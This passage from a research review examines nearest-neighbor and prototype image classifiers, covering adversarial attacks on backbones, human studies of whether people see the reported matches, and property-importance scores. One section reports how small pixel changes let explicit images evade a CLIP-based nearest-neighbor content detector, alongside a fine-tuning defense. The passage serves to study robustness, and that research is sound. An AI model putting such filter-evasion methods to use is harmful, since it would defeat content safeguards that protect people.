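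Early layers were harder to manipulate. With δ = 10 at the second convolutional layer, about 66% of the distance to the guide remained, compared with 12% at the last hidden layer. This should favor a method that counts neighbors at every layer, and Papernot and McDaniel tested theirs against the same kind of attack. They aimed it at the first layer and used the closest picture from another class at that layer as the guide. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers, with pixel changes limited to 0.3 and 0.1 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 and 26 levels out of 255). Many of the successful pictures were ambiguous to a person or showed the wrong digit, so the neighbors changed partly because the pictures' appearance did. The test covered only one attack, and Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger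 one for neighbor classifiers and found successful examples on handwritten digits, so the 19.6% understates how often an attacker can succeed.

### Later backbones

The networks in these experiments are old, but newer and larger backbones are no harder to manipulate unless their training includes altered pictures. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2, the self-supervised backbone that Geirhos and colleagues used for their vote. They lowered the cosine similarity between the altered picture's vector and the original's, without using a target image. The root-mean-square change in pixel values was about 2.5 levels out of 255.

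Retrieval on photographs of Oxford buildings was measured by mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant photograph ranks above every irrelevant one. On the easy part of the set, the scores of the four sizes of DINOv2 fell from between 82.1 and 87.9 to between 0.6 and 7.4, with the largest model keeping the highest score. Ordinary changes did far less harm. In a classification test with the smallest DINOv2, blurring, JPEG compression and removing all color each lowered accuracy by less than two points.

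The attack only pushes a vector away from its original position, so it causes missed matches but does not control which images become the new neighbors. It also depends on the attacker having the right backbone. When Pulfer and colleagues retrained all of DINOv2's weights for ImageNet classification, images made to attack the public version had little effect, and accuracy on them was 92.4%. After lighter retraining, which adds small adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged, accuracy was 10.4%.

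An attacker can also alter an image slightly so that a modern backbone places it near images the attacker has chosen. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built a classifier to detect sexually explicit images, which gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbor among 1,500 stored pictures. With a standard CLIP backbone, it recognized 91.6% of the explicit images. The researchers then changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 to move the images' vectors toward those of 16 harmless pictures. After this change, only 4.2% of the explicit images still had an explicit nearest neighbor, and 89.0% had a harmless one. The attack used the backbone but had no access to the 1,500 stored pictures, so keeping them secret gave no protection.

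Croce and colleagues reduced the damage with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the backbone to give an altered picture nearly the same vector as the original network gave the unaltered one. With this backbone, the classifier recognized 92.2% of explicit images before the attack and 75.0% after it. When the attack instead pushed harmless pictures toward explicit ones, the classifier classified only 50.6% of them correctly.

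Adversarial fine-tuning also brought latent distances somewhat closer to human judgments. The researchers used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more similar to a reference image. Cosine similarity from standard DINO and CLIP backbones agreed with the human choice on 82% to 90% of the items, but on about 1% or fewer after an attack changed the reference's pixel values by at most 4 levels. The fine-tuned versions agreed on 87% to 92% before the attack and 65% to 82% after it. On the distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues collected, no version agreed with people on more than about 30% of the items under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore makes a backbone's neighbors more stable, but how stable they are depends heavily on the kind of picture.

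### Whether retrieved neighbors help people judge a label

Researchers have tested how useful retrieved neighbors are mainly by asking people to catch a model's errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay participants online, 161 for ImageNet pictures and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. Each participant saw a picture with the label and confidence of a ResNet-34 classifier and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were nearest to the input in latent space. The other three groups each saw a different type of heatmap. Two types marked pixels important to the classifier, and the third marked the main object. Each group had at least 30 participants, and the analysis used 30 answers from each person.

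| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Stanford Dogs accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.08% | 57.20% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.06% | 61.67% |

Showing nearest neighbors gave the best result on ImageNet but one of the two worst on dogs, where it was significantly worse than showing nothing extra. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had natural errors, and a third had small pixel changes that caused a wrong label. If the trials drew evenly on these three kinds of picture, someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%. All five groups of participants scored lower than that on dogs, so they accepted too many labels.

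Much of the harm came from the altered pictures. When the researchers left them out and weighted the remaining pictures by how often each kind occurs in practice, participants with neighbors reached 82.88% on dogs. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, gave 81.14%. On altered dog pictures, the neighbors often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants agreed with the wrong label. A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers compared neighbors only with GradCAM heatmaps. The six who saw neighbors averaged 76.67% and the five who saw heatmaps averaged 68.00%, but the groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

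The classifier shown with these neighbors had not used them. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested neighbors that did determine the label, in the experiment that included the simple 20-neighbor vote. They also built two models that compare parts of the photographs. Both take the 50 nearest training photographs, re-rank them by how well five patches of the input match five patches of each candidate, and assign the label by a vote among the top 20.

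EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to rearrange one image's patches into the other's, and keeps the five patch pairs with the largest weights. CHM-Corr first uses a separate network to match each of the input's 49 patches to one in the candidate, then keeps the five pairs with the highest cosine similarity among the patches that matter most. The display shows up to five neighbors with boxes around the matched patches. To isolate the effect of the boxes, some participants saw the same neighbors without them.

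The ImageNet part had 354 participants, about as many as the bird part, with about 60 in each condition. Half of the labels they judged were wrong.

| Shown with label and confidence | Bird accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else (ResNet-50 classifier) | 65.50% | 81.56% |
| Neighbors from the simple vote | 64.75% | 75.76% |
| EMD-Corr neighbors with boxes | 67.64% | 78.87% |
| EMD-Corr neighbors without boxes | 64.12% | 77.72% |
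| CHM-Corr neighbors with boxes | 69.72% | 77.23% |
| CHM-Corr neighbors without boxes | 65.72% | 77.56% |

Boxes improved accuracy on birds by about four points, and the differences were statistically significant. On ImageNet they made no significant difference, and participants who saw no neighbors did best. Part of the gap between models may come from the test pictures, because the researchers drew a separate sample for each classifier. The comparison with and without boxes avoids this problem because the neighbors were the same.

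Participants who saw neighbors from the simple vote rejected only 33.22% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41.22% for those who saw no neighbors and 53.45% for those who saw CHM-Corr's neighbors with boxes. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 96% of the correct labels. Participants who saw CHM-Corr's boxes accepted fewer correct labels, 85.99%, but this loss was smaller than the gain on wrong ones. The display that helped people most came from the least accurate of these bird models, CHM-Corr, at 83.27%.

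### Whether people find the neighbors similar

Neither experiment collected similarity ratings. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found neighbors useful when they looked different from the input. For example, the classifier had labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. On the altered dog pictures, neighbors were harmful because they looked so similar to the input. Better perceptual matches could therefore make it harder to catch errors between look-alike classes.

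Nguyen and colleagues (2022) suggest that neighbors from the simple vote mislead people because they resemble the input as whole images, whether or not the label is right. They found that these neighbors are more alike than the re-ranked ones by two automatic measures of image similarity. They also suggest that boxes on background patches made participants doubt the label. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require similarity ratings.

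The patches that help the model can differ from the ones a birder would choose. Replacing CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with five standard body parts, such as the beak and tail, lowered accuracy on birds from 83.27% to about 81.5%. With 15 body parts, accuracy was 82.27%. The automatic patches can lie in the background, so a user may find a match irrelevant to the bird even when it improves the vote.

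Recent work with newer backbones checks retrieved neighbors in ways closer to a similarity judgment. In *RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark about changes in satellite and aerial images, SigLIP, a backbone trained on images with text, retrieved patches for 100 test images, and one annotator judged whether each patch showed the same class of object as the query. For all 100 images, at least one of the five nearest patches showed the right class. However, patches of the same class, such as two that both show buildings, may not look alike, and judgments from a single annotator can't show how much people would disagree.

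*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) uses GPT-4o in place of human judges because expert annotation is slow and expensive. GPT-4o was shown a query image and three sets of neighbors, found by Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the paper's new method, and asked which set best matched the query visually. The substitution is defensible, since GPT-4o's ratings tracked human ones in the rock study by Sanders and colleagues. But the prompt identified which set came from the "proposed method", which could have swayed GPT-4o's choice. Choosing the best of three sets also doesn't establish that people would find any of them similar to the query.

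## Whether people see the matches that prototype networks report

Two research groups have asked large numbers of people to judge prototypes shown beside the image regions they matched. In both cases, people's judgments agreed poorly with the models' matches. One of the groups also found that people could predict ProtoPNet's decisions almost perfectly from its explanations, so a person can predict a decision without agreeing with the matches behind it.

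### Similarity ratings in HIVE

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a set of tasks for testing whether explanations of image models are useful to people. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues used these tasks to test two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heatmaps, GradCAM and BagNet. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

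Kim and colleagues used two main tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the model was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four labels of the same photograph and picked the correct label. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of what they knew about birds.

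Pilot studies had shown that the full explanations overwhelmed people. ProtoPNet's explanation of a single label contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights. Kim and colleagues showed participants only the pairs of prototype and matched region and asked them to rate how similar each pair was. ProtoTree has 511 forks, and a photograph passes through up to ten of them. Participants saw the model's choices at the earlier forks and decided at the last two whether the prototype was present in the photograph.

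For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, close to no relationship. The distinction task also suggests a weak relationship. Participants reached the correct label in 33.8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. This required the right choice at two forks, so if the choices were independent and equally hard, participants got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so difficulty understanding the tree does not explain these results.

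The ProtoPNet result is harder to interpret. ProtoPNet's scores are not on a common scale across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of values. It was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12), neither significantly different from zero. Both p-values are what ten data points would give, and ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species. With ten points, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 or stronger to be significant, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship.

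The sign of the correlation is also ambiguous. If Kim and colleagues correlated the ratings with the scores, a negative value means that people found the higher-scoring matches less alike. It means that people and the model tended to agree if the matches were instead numbered from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Their conclusion that there was "no significant negative correlation", and hence a gap in judgment, fits the second reading better. The ProtoPNet figures are therefore weak evidence for a gap, and the ProtoTree figure is the stronger of HIVE's two results.

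### Accepting or rejecting matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, criticize HIVE for covering only two prototype networks and one dataset. They also object to its fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. Finally, they criticize it for hiding the models' scores and using the default rectangles, which can cover much more than the region that matched.

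The objection to the ratings is valid but limited. Noisy ratings pull a correlation toward zero, so the true correlation for ProtoTree could be somewhat stronger than 0.06. The objection to the rectangles is more serious for that result. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoTree's default display often marks an area outside the bird, so some participants in HIVE may have rated a patch of branches that had little to do with the score.

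To avoid both problems, Davoodi and colleagues asked participants to choose rather than rate, and outlined the area where the heatmap exceeded 70%. The outline leaves out the extra area that a rectangle adds, but if the heatmap is in the wrong place, the outline will be too.

The researchers tested six prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW. Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes consist of pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW adds training terms meant to keep prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. For comparison, the researchers included ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups the segments into concepts by their vectors. The images came from CUB-200-2011, from Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, and from seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their relatives.

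Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first had to get a perfect score on a qualification test. In the comparative task, they saw two matches from different models, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched, and chose the match whose prototype and region were conceptually closer. The researchers used only the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. In the absolute task, workers could also answer "Both" if both matches were similar or "None" if neither was. For ACE, which does not classify, a match was two patches from the same concept.

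A separate absolute task asked whether the prototypes were good on their own, meaning that the outlined patch showed an identifying part of the subject and nothing else. The results were as follows:

| Model | Prototype good on its own | Match preferred in the comparative task | Match judged similar in the absolute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 71.88% | 42.98% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 64.47% | 40.41% |
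| SPARROW | 51.79% | 43.89% | 36.74% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 46.12% | 35.03% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 51.93% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 48.25% | 31.71% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 22.63% | 30.56% |

The comparative similarity task used 1,156 pairs of matches and the absolute one 1,984. Workers judged fewer than half of each model's matches to be similar. ProtoTree shows most clearly that a good prototype does not guarantee a good match. Workers approved of nearly nine in ten of its prototypes but accepted only about a third of its matches, so they could usually see what a prototype showed but often did not see it in the matched region.

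In a side experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with only one prototype per class, yet its matches looked very dissimilar. They suggest this is because the model labels a picture correctly whenever the picture is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, and the closest of seven can still look quite different.

In the absolute task, a match's percentage depends partly on which match it is shown with, even though workers can answer "Both" or "None". A worker who finds both matches similar can reasonably choose only the more similar one, because the instructions also ask for the closer pair. The other match then counts as dissimilar. A worker who finds neither very similar may still pick the better one, which then counts as similar. ProtoPNet's percentage was 49.02% in pairs with TesNet and 31.18% in pairs with ACE.

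The two tasks also gave very different results when ProtoPNet was paired with ACE. When workers had to choose one match, they preferred ProtoPNet's 87.30% of the time. In the absolute task, the two models' shares in these pairs were almost the same, 31.18% for ProtoPNet and 29.03% for ACE. A forced choice can turn a small but consistent difference into a large majority, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But each pairing of two models contributed only about a hundred pairs, so the results for any one pairing are also noisy. Each model appeared in roughly 570 pairs, which is enough to separate TesNet from ACE but too few to establish that TesNet's matches are better than ProtoPNet's.

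The options do support a weaker conclusion. If workers had always picked exactly one match, or had clicked at random among the four answers, the average share would have been 50%. It was about 36%, which implies that they answered "None" more often than "Both" by roughly 28 percentage points. Workers did not judge a majority of the most important matches to be similar, even though their instructions gave a lenient example of dissimilarity, a face next to paws. However, Davoodi and colleagues did not show workers pairs of patches that certainly depict the same part of the same species, so it is unclear how far 40% is below the attainable maximum.

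### Predicting a decision without agreeing with the matches

The same researchers asked workers to predict which class a model had chosen. Workers saw the photograph and the ten highest-scoring prototypes, sorted from strongest to weakest, each next to the region it matched. The researchers labeled each prototype with its class number instead of the class name, so that knowledge of birds or cars would not help. They also gave each one a confidence level, which was 100% for the strongest prototype and proportionally lower for the others. Across 607 such displays, workers correctly predicted ProtoPNet's choice 96.01% of the time. The figures were 92.86% for TesNet, 89.92% for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.40% for SPARROW and 48.77% for ProtoPool.

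These results are compatible with the 40% acceptance rate for ProtoPNet's matches because workers could predict the class without comparing any patches. For example, if seven of the ten prototypes, including the three strongest, carry the number 112 and the other three carry different numbers, a worker who answers 112 without looking at the pictures will almost certainly be right. According to the instructions, the model chooses based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, which is close to ProtoPNet's actual rule of adding up weighted scores for each species.

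The choice of photographs also helped, because Davoodi and colleagues used only those for which the model's ten strongest prototypes alone led to the same decision as its full set. With the other photographs, workers could have added up the ten prototypes correctly and still named the wrong class. This filter matters most for ProtoPool, which kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202. ProtoPool's prototypes also belong to several classes, so workers saw three class numbers for each.

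Participants are much less accurate when they have to judge the label from the patches alone. In HIVE's distinction task, they saw ProtoPNet's matches for four labels, without scores or species names. The model had classified every photograph correctly, so the correct label was also the model's choice. Participants picked it 54.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) lists an even lower figure for ProtoPNet, apparently from earlier work. In that test, participants saw explanations for the model's top two classes and said which one it chose. They were right 51.5% of the time, which is not statistically different from the 50% expected from guessing. These studies used different participants, photographs and displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the patches alone clearly gave people far less information than the scores beside them.

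The 96% result therefore shows only that people can follow the last step of the calculation, from scores to label, not that they can predict which patches will match. Kim and colleagues mention a stricter design by another research group, in which participants study examples of a model's predictions and explanations, then predict its output for a new picture without seeing an explanation.

### Confirmation bias

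Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a claim one has already heard and to give it extra weight. A prototype display presents two patches as alike. The viewer then looks for something they share, and any two bird heads share an eye, a beak and a rounded outline. ProtoPNet also reports a match for every prototype in every image, because it keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype even if all of them are low.

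HIVE's agreement task measured how often people accepted a prediction after seeing its explanation. Averaged over all methods and datasets, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Borycki and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with EPIC, a method that adds prototype explanations to an already trained network without changing its predictions. They had 60 participants per dataset, each answering 20 questions. They also list results for InfoDisent, a related method that replaces the network's last layer. On bird photographs, the shares of accepted predictions were:

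| Explanation | Source | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Kim and colleagues | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Kim and colleagues | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | Kim and colleagues | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Kim and colleagues | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| EPIC | Borycki and colleagues | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| InfoDisent | Borycki and colleagues | 80.7% | 57.3% |

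With EPIC, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. On ImageNet pictures they did slightly better, accepting 63.7% of correct predictions and 55.3% of wrong ones. Of the methods in the table, participants accepted the fewest wrong predictions with ProtoPNet (53.6%), but they varied so much that this rate is indistinguishable from guessing.

Besides bias, these rates may reflect an assumption that a published model is usually right, which people may rely on when they cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet usually is right. To separate the two possible reasons, researchers would need a group that judges the same predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left this group out because they had hidden the species names, so its participants would have had nothing to judge. The closest available comparison uses whole-image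 neighbors. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw neighbors from a simple vote rejected fewer wrong bird labels than people who saw none. That result supports bias as a reason, although it does not concern prototypes.

People are less likely to simply accept an explanation when they have to compare several. Kim and colleagues designed the distinction task partly for this reason. Davoodi and colleagues' comparative task has the same advantage, since workers have to compare two matches that are both presented as similar. In actual use, however, people normally see only the explanation for the label that the model chose.

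People also like explanations regardless of how well they can use them. Participants in HIVE said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 after the task, between fair and good, and lowered this to 3.5 after learning how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

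One user study, in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points in the other direction. Two groups of 25 people judged an agent that drives a car in a simulated race, with either prototypes or no explanation. The prototypes, which were typical driving situations from the agent's experience, helped people anticipate when the agent would fail but did not raise their reported confidence overall. This result may not carry over to bird photographs, because a driving situation may be easier to compare than a patch of plumage, but it shows that prototypes need not make people more trusting.

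### Tests with newer models

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), the largest 2026 study of matches, tested whether people could tell which part of a new picture a model would match. Like EPIC, it did not repeat HIVE's comparison of similarity ratings with model scores. Its model, also called DisParQ, assigns every region of an image to exactly one part concept, using vectors from the self-supervised backbone DINOv2. The study compared this model with PIP-Net, a prototype network that uses the channels of the backbone's output as prototypes, and CFM, which finds concepts in a backbone trained on images and text.

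The 120 participants saw the patches that best matched a concept, next to a new image with four marked regions. They had to pick the region that the model had matched to the concept, or "None of the above". Guessing would give at most 25% accuracy.

| Method | All pictures | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.05% | 65.00% | 72.86% | 69.29% |
| PIP-Net | 60.12% | 63.57% | 63.57% | 53.21% |
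| CFM | 51.50% | 50.00% | 56.67% | 48.57% |

PartImageNet is a set of ImageNet pictures with labeled object parts. On birds, DisParQ and PIP-Net did not differ significantly, so the newer method's advantage comes from the other pictures. Participants did much better than guessing with all three methods, which suggests that people and models agree on matches more often than the earlier studies implied. But the task is easier than judging similarity, because the four regions usually show different parts. A participant who recognizes that the concept is a wheel can pick the wheel even if it looks little like the examples. Even with the best method, participants chose wrongly almost a third of the time.

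Pardyl and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly all the patches for a concept showed the same visual feature. DisParQ had the highest average rating, and its lead was largest on birds. On PartImageNet, participants gave all three methods similarly low ratings, even though they found DisParQ's regions there 69% of the time. People can evidently identify the part a concept stands for even when they think its examples have little in common.

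*Tell me why* (2025) measures the consistency of prototypes that come from a large pretrained backbone. For each of 77 prototypes, the researchers drew 50 random samples in which the prototype had contributed to a prediction and counted how many fell into the most common human category, such as "breast" of a bird or "human". On average 86% did, and 17 prototypes were fully consistent. One prototype responded to text in the picture, such as a signature, which the researchers treat as a possible unwanted bias in the data. This is a loose measure of similarity, since two samples can both count as "human" and look quite different.

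For whole images, agreement between recent backbones and people is much higher than HIVE's 0.06. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compares distances in several backbones with three sets of human similarity data. For the base-sized DINOv2, the rank correlations were 0.52 on 3,400 pairs of object pictures, 0.55 on 1,390 pairs of ImageNet pictures and 0.68 on 45 pairs of categories. Much of the variation in human judgments remains unexplained. These pairs also came from many different categories, whereas ProtoTree's participants compared parts of birds, so the difference from 0.06 reflects the task as well as the backbone.

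Some researchers avoid human studies because of the effort involved. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) acknowledges that human judgments would be ideal for comparing a picture with the prototypes selected for it, but uses the automatic measures LPIPS and DISTS because they are more feasible. LPIPS, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on distorted patches, is itself a distance between a network's activations, adjusted to fit human choices. A good LPIPS score therefore shows that a match selected by one network is also close according to another, but people may still not see the resemblance.

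Kim and colleagues note that an ideal evaluation would involve experts, such as birders, in a realistic setting. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports a small test of this kind with one radiologist, who rated her satisfaction with ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses from 1 to 5. She gave low ratings to explanations that highlighted irrelevant regions or missed regions she would have looked at. She found the explanations convincing for 89% of the masses that the model called malignant, with an average rating of 4.1, but sufficiently satisfying for only 50% of those it called benign. Because she saw the model's label with each explanation, her ratings are open to the same confirmation bias as in HIVE. The test also doesn't show whether other radiologists would see the same likeness.

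## Measuring how much color, shape and texture contribute to a match

When people reject a match that a prototype network reports, they usually cannot find out what the network responded to, because the similarity score is a single number. Some of the rejections that Davoodi and colleagues recorded may have occurred because the workers judged different properties from those the network responded to. For example, a worker may compare the colors of two patches while the network responds mainly to a pattern of dots.

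Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to measure how much each visual property contributes to the similarity score. Their program changes one property of a photograph, passes the original and the changed version through ProtoPNet, and records how far the score falls. If a blue bird still matches a prototype almost as well after the program has turned it purple, hue mattered little to that match. One prototype shows the head of a white pelican, and it is unclear from the displayed patch whether it stands for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. The score fell when the program changed the hue or the shape, so both contributed to the match.

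### Changing one property of the photograph

Nauta and colleagues chose the properties from a list of features that designers use to distinguish marks on a chart. They dropped position, size and angle because they expected the network to be insensitive to them. They left out overall brightness because people recognize objects equally well over a wide range of daylight. They kept contrast, which people need to see edges, and added texture, which simple chart marks lack.

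| Property | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift the hue value of every pixel |
| Saturation | Average the photograph with its grayscale copy |
| Contrast | Average every pixel with the photograph's mean gray value |
| Shape | Shift pixels along a sine wave, horizontally and vertically, which bends outlines |
| Texture | Apply non-local means denoising, a filter that smooths fine patterns and mostly preserves outlines |

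Each change applies to the whole photograph, while the prototype's vector stays the same. With g for the score between the prototype and the original photograph, and ĝ for the score after the change, the importance of the property for this one match is

local importance = g − ĝ.

A value near zero means the property hardly mattered. A negative value means the change brought the image part closer to the prototype.

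Both scores have to refer to the same image part. After a change, a prototype's highest score might move from the beak to the wing, and the difference would then compare two parts of the bird. Nauta and colleagues therefore compute ĝ at the position of the original match. When ProtoPNet classifies the changed photograph, however, it uses the new highest score, which cannot be lower than ĝ. The local importance is therefore at least as large as the fall in the score that the network uses for its label, and sometimes larger.

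### From one photograph to a whole prototype

Every test photograph has 2,000 local explanations, one for each prototype, and each has five numbers. Users who want to know what a prototype responds to in general need a summary. Nauta and colleagues average the local importance over all training photographs, and weight each photograph by its original score:

global importance = Σ gₖ (gₖ − ĝₖ) / Σ gₖ,

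where k runs over the training photographs. An invented example with three photographs and a change of hue shows the effect of the weights:

| Photograph | Original score | Score after the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear match | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, weak match | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C, part absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weighted mean is (6 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / (6 + 2 + 0.5) = 19 / 8.5, or about 2.24. The plain mean of the three drops is 1.17. Photograph C lowers the plain mean although it provides no evidence about whether the prototype depends on hue. If the prototype stands for a red crown and the bird's crown is not visible, changing the hue has no match to weaken, so the drop is zero whether or not the prototype depends on red.

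The weights reduce this problem but do not remove it, because ProtoPNet's score is above zero even when the part is absent. Suppose a prototype behaves as in photograph A on the 30 or so training photographs of its own species and as in photograph C on the nearly 6,000 others. Its global importance for hue is then only 0.17, although changing the hue halves the score wherever the part is present. If the other photographs score 0.1 instead of 0.5, the global importance rises to 0.70. Two prototypes that depend equally on hue can therefore differ in global importance because one responds more strongly to birds that lack the part.

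Because ProtoPNet's score is logarithmic, the same increase in squared distance lowers it more when the match was close to begin with. With ε = 0.0001, the score's fall from 6 to 3 in photograph A corresponds to an increase in squared distance from 0.002 to 0.052, and its fall from 2 to 1.5 in photograph B corresponds to an increase from 0.16 to 0.29. The increase in B is more than twice as large, but the drop in score is only a sixth as large. The weights then emphasize close matches again. This does not harm comparisons of the five properties within one photograph, since all five start from the same score, but it makes local scores from different photographs harder to compare.

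### What bird prototypes respond to

Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on cropped CUB-200-2011 photographs with a DenseNet-121 backbone and the usual 2,000 prototypes. They report an accuracy of 77.42% in one version of their paper and 78.3% in the other. Both figures are below the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues reported with this backbone. Nauta and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the network adapted too closely to its training photographs.

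For many prototypes, the important properties were the ones a person would pick out from the displayed patch, but others were misleading. One shows webbed feet, which suggests that shape matters, but it responds to red. Another shows a red eye but responds to the stripes around the eye. A user who sees only the patches would expect the first to match other webbed feet and the second to match other red eyes.

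Nauta and colleagues examined another prototype more closely, a green patch of a spotted catbird that ProtoPNet matched with high scores to birds of other species that were not green. For one such pair, the local scores marked texture, contrast and shape as important, while the prototype's global scores marked texture, contrast and saturation. Hue was unimportant in both cases. The researchers then looked up the test photographs of other species that scored highest on this prototype and found dots that stood out strongly from their background. This is the best evidence that the scores capture something real, because the check uses unmodified photographs, but it covers only one prototype, which the researchers selected and judged themselves.

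In the catbird example, the two falsely matched patches differ in color but share a dotted pattern, and a user who knows this can see why the network matched them. Whether the scores help users is an open question, because Nauta and colleagues evaluated them by inspecting examples, not with participants.

Across all 2,000 prototypes, the median global importance of each of the five properties was close to zero. The importance of hue and shape varied a lot between prototypes in both versions of the paper, so they matter greatly for some prototypes and hardly at all for others. The importance of texture varied about as much in one version but only a little in the other, so the order of the properties by how much their importance varies is not stable between two versions of the same experiment.

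### Prototypes that are close in latent space

The importance scores could also show whether a species' ten prototypes are ten different reasons. Of the 2,000 prototypes, 82 were exact copies of another. Nauta and colleagues tested whether prototypes that merely look alike also respond to the same properties. To avoid judging likeness subjectively, they counted two prototypes of one species as visually similar if the distance between their vectors was below 0.15, which was true of 194 of the 9,000 possible pairs. The average distance between two prototypes' lists of five global scores was 0.013 for the similar pairs and 0.119 for all pairs. The researchers concluded that visually similar prototypes respond to the same properties and are often redundant.

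Nauta and colleagues developed the scores because image parts that are close in latent space may not look alike to people, yet this analysis uses that closeness as its measure of visual similarity. By ProtoPNet's formula, two vectors less than 0.15 apart have a similarity score of at least 3.8, so the "visually similar" pairs are the ones the network would score highly. The result is also nearly guaranteed mathematically. Two nearly identical vectors have nearly the same distance to every image part, before and after any change, so their scores must fall by similar amounts.

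A proper test would start with prototypes that people find alike, and the paper includes a few examples. In most sets of prototypes that show the same part of the same species, the prototypes had similar importance scores. But in one set of three blue-green patches, one prototype responded to different properties from the other two. Such cases matter because users can't see the difference in the display.

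Two of the paper's statistics also need correcting. The 0.15 limit applies to every similar pair, and the average latent distance among these pairs is given as 0.129, with a standard deviation of 0.103. Numbers between 0 and 0.15 with that average cannot have a standard deviation that large. Nauta and colleagues also use Welch's t-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ, and report no significant difference. But their p-values are below 3.5⁻¹¹, which is about one in a million. A p-value that small is strong evidence of a difference, so the test does not support their claim. The same holds if the exponent is a misprint for 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

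### Making the five changes equally strong

Comparing the importance of hue and texture is fair only if both are changed equally strongly. If the program turned every photograph black to lower its contrast, contrast would always seem important. Nauta and colleagues set the strengths so that each change moved the photographs about the same distance, 0.0002, in the network's latent space.

The difficulty is that the program measures the strength of each change with the network under test. If the network is barely sensitive to hue, a mild hue change barely moves the vectors, so the program has to strengthen it until it moves them as far as a mild texture change does. A person would see a bird in glaring false colors next to a slightly smoothed one, but the importance scores would treat the two changes as equal. The adjustment therefore removes much of the overall difference between properties,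 a difference that a user might want to know about.

The medians near zero are weak evidence for Nauta and colleagues' interpretation that ProtoPNet uses all five properties to a similar degree and that the strengths were suitable. The strengths were set to produce similar effects, and the many photographs in which a part is absent push every global score toward zero. The scores are better suited to comparing prototypes on one property, for example to find those that depend most on hue.

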